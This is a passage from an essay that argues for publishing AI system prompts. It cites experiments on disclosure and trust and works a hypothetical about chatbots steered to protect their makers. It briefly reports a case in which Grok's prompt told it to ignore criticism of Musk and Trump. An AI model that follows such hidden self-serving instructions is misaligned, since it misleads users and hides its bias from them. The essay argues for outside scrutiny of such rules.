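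Other evidence favours openness. In experiments by Nyhan and colleagues on the Flight 800 conspiracy theory, reading complete documents lowered belief in the theory, and even reading censored versions didn't raise it.

Most of this research measures trust, and a fall in trust isn't always a failure. If a published prompt reveals that a chatbot protects its maker, people ought to trust it less. Suppose 10% of people distrust every system before developers publish anything. After they publish, 60% distrust the systems steered to protect their makers, and 15% distrust the others, because some readers misunderstand what they see. Average trust has fallen, and some companies that did nothing wrong have a real grievance, but the gap in distrust between the two kinds of system has grown from zero to 45 points.

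Companies can reduce the misreadings by publishing each rule with its reason, its date and the product it applies to. They can't expect most users to read this. It matters more that a few independent people with enough time can check the rules and tell everyone else what they find. The public learned of the instruction that had Grok ignore criticism of Musk and Trump because a few users read the prompt and posted it.
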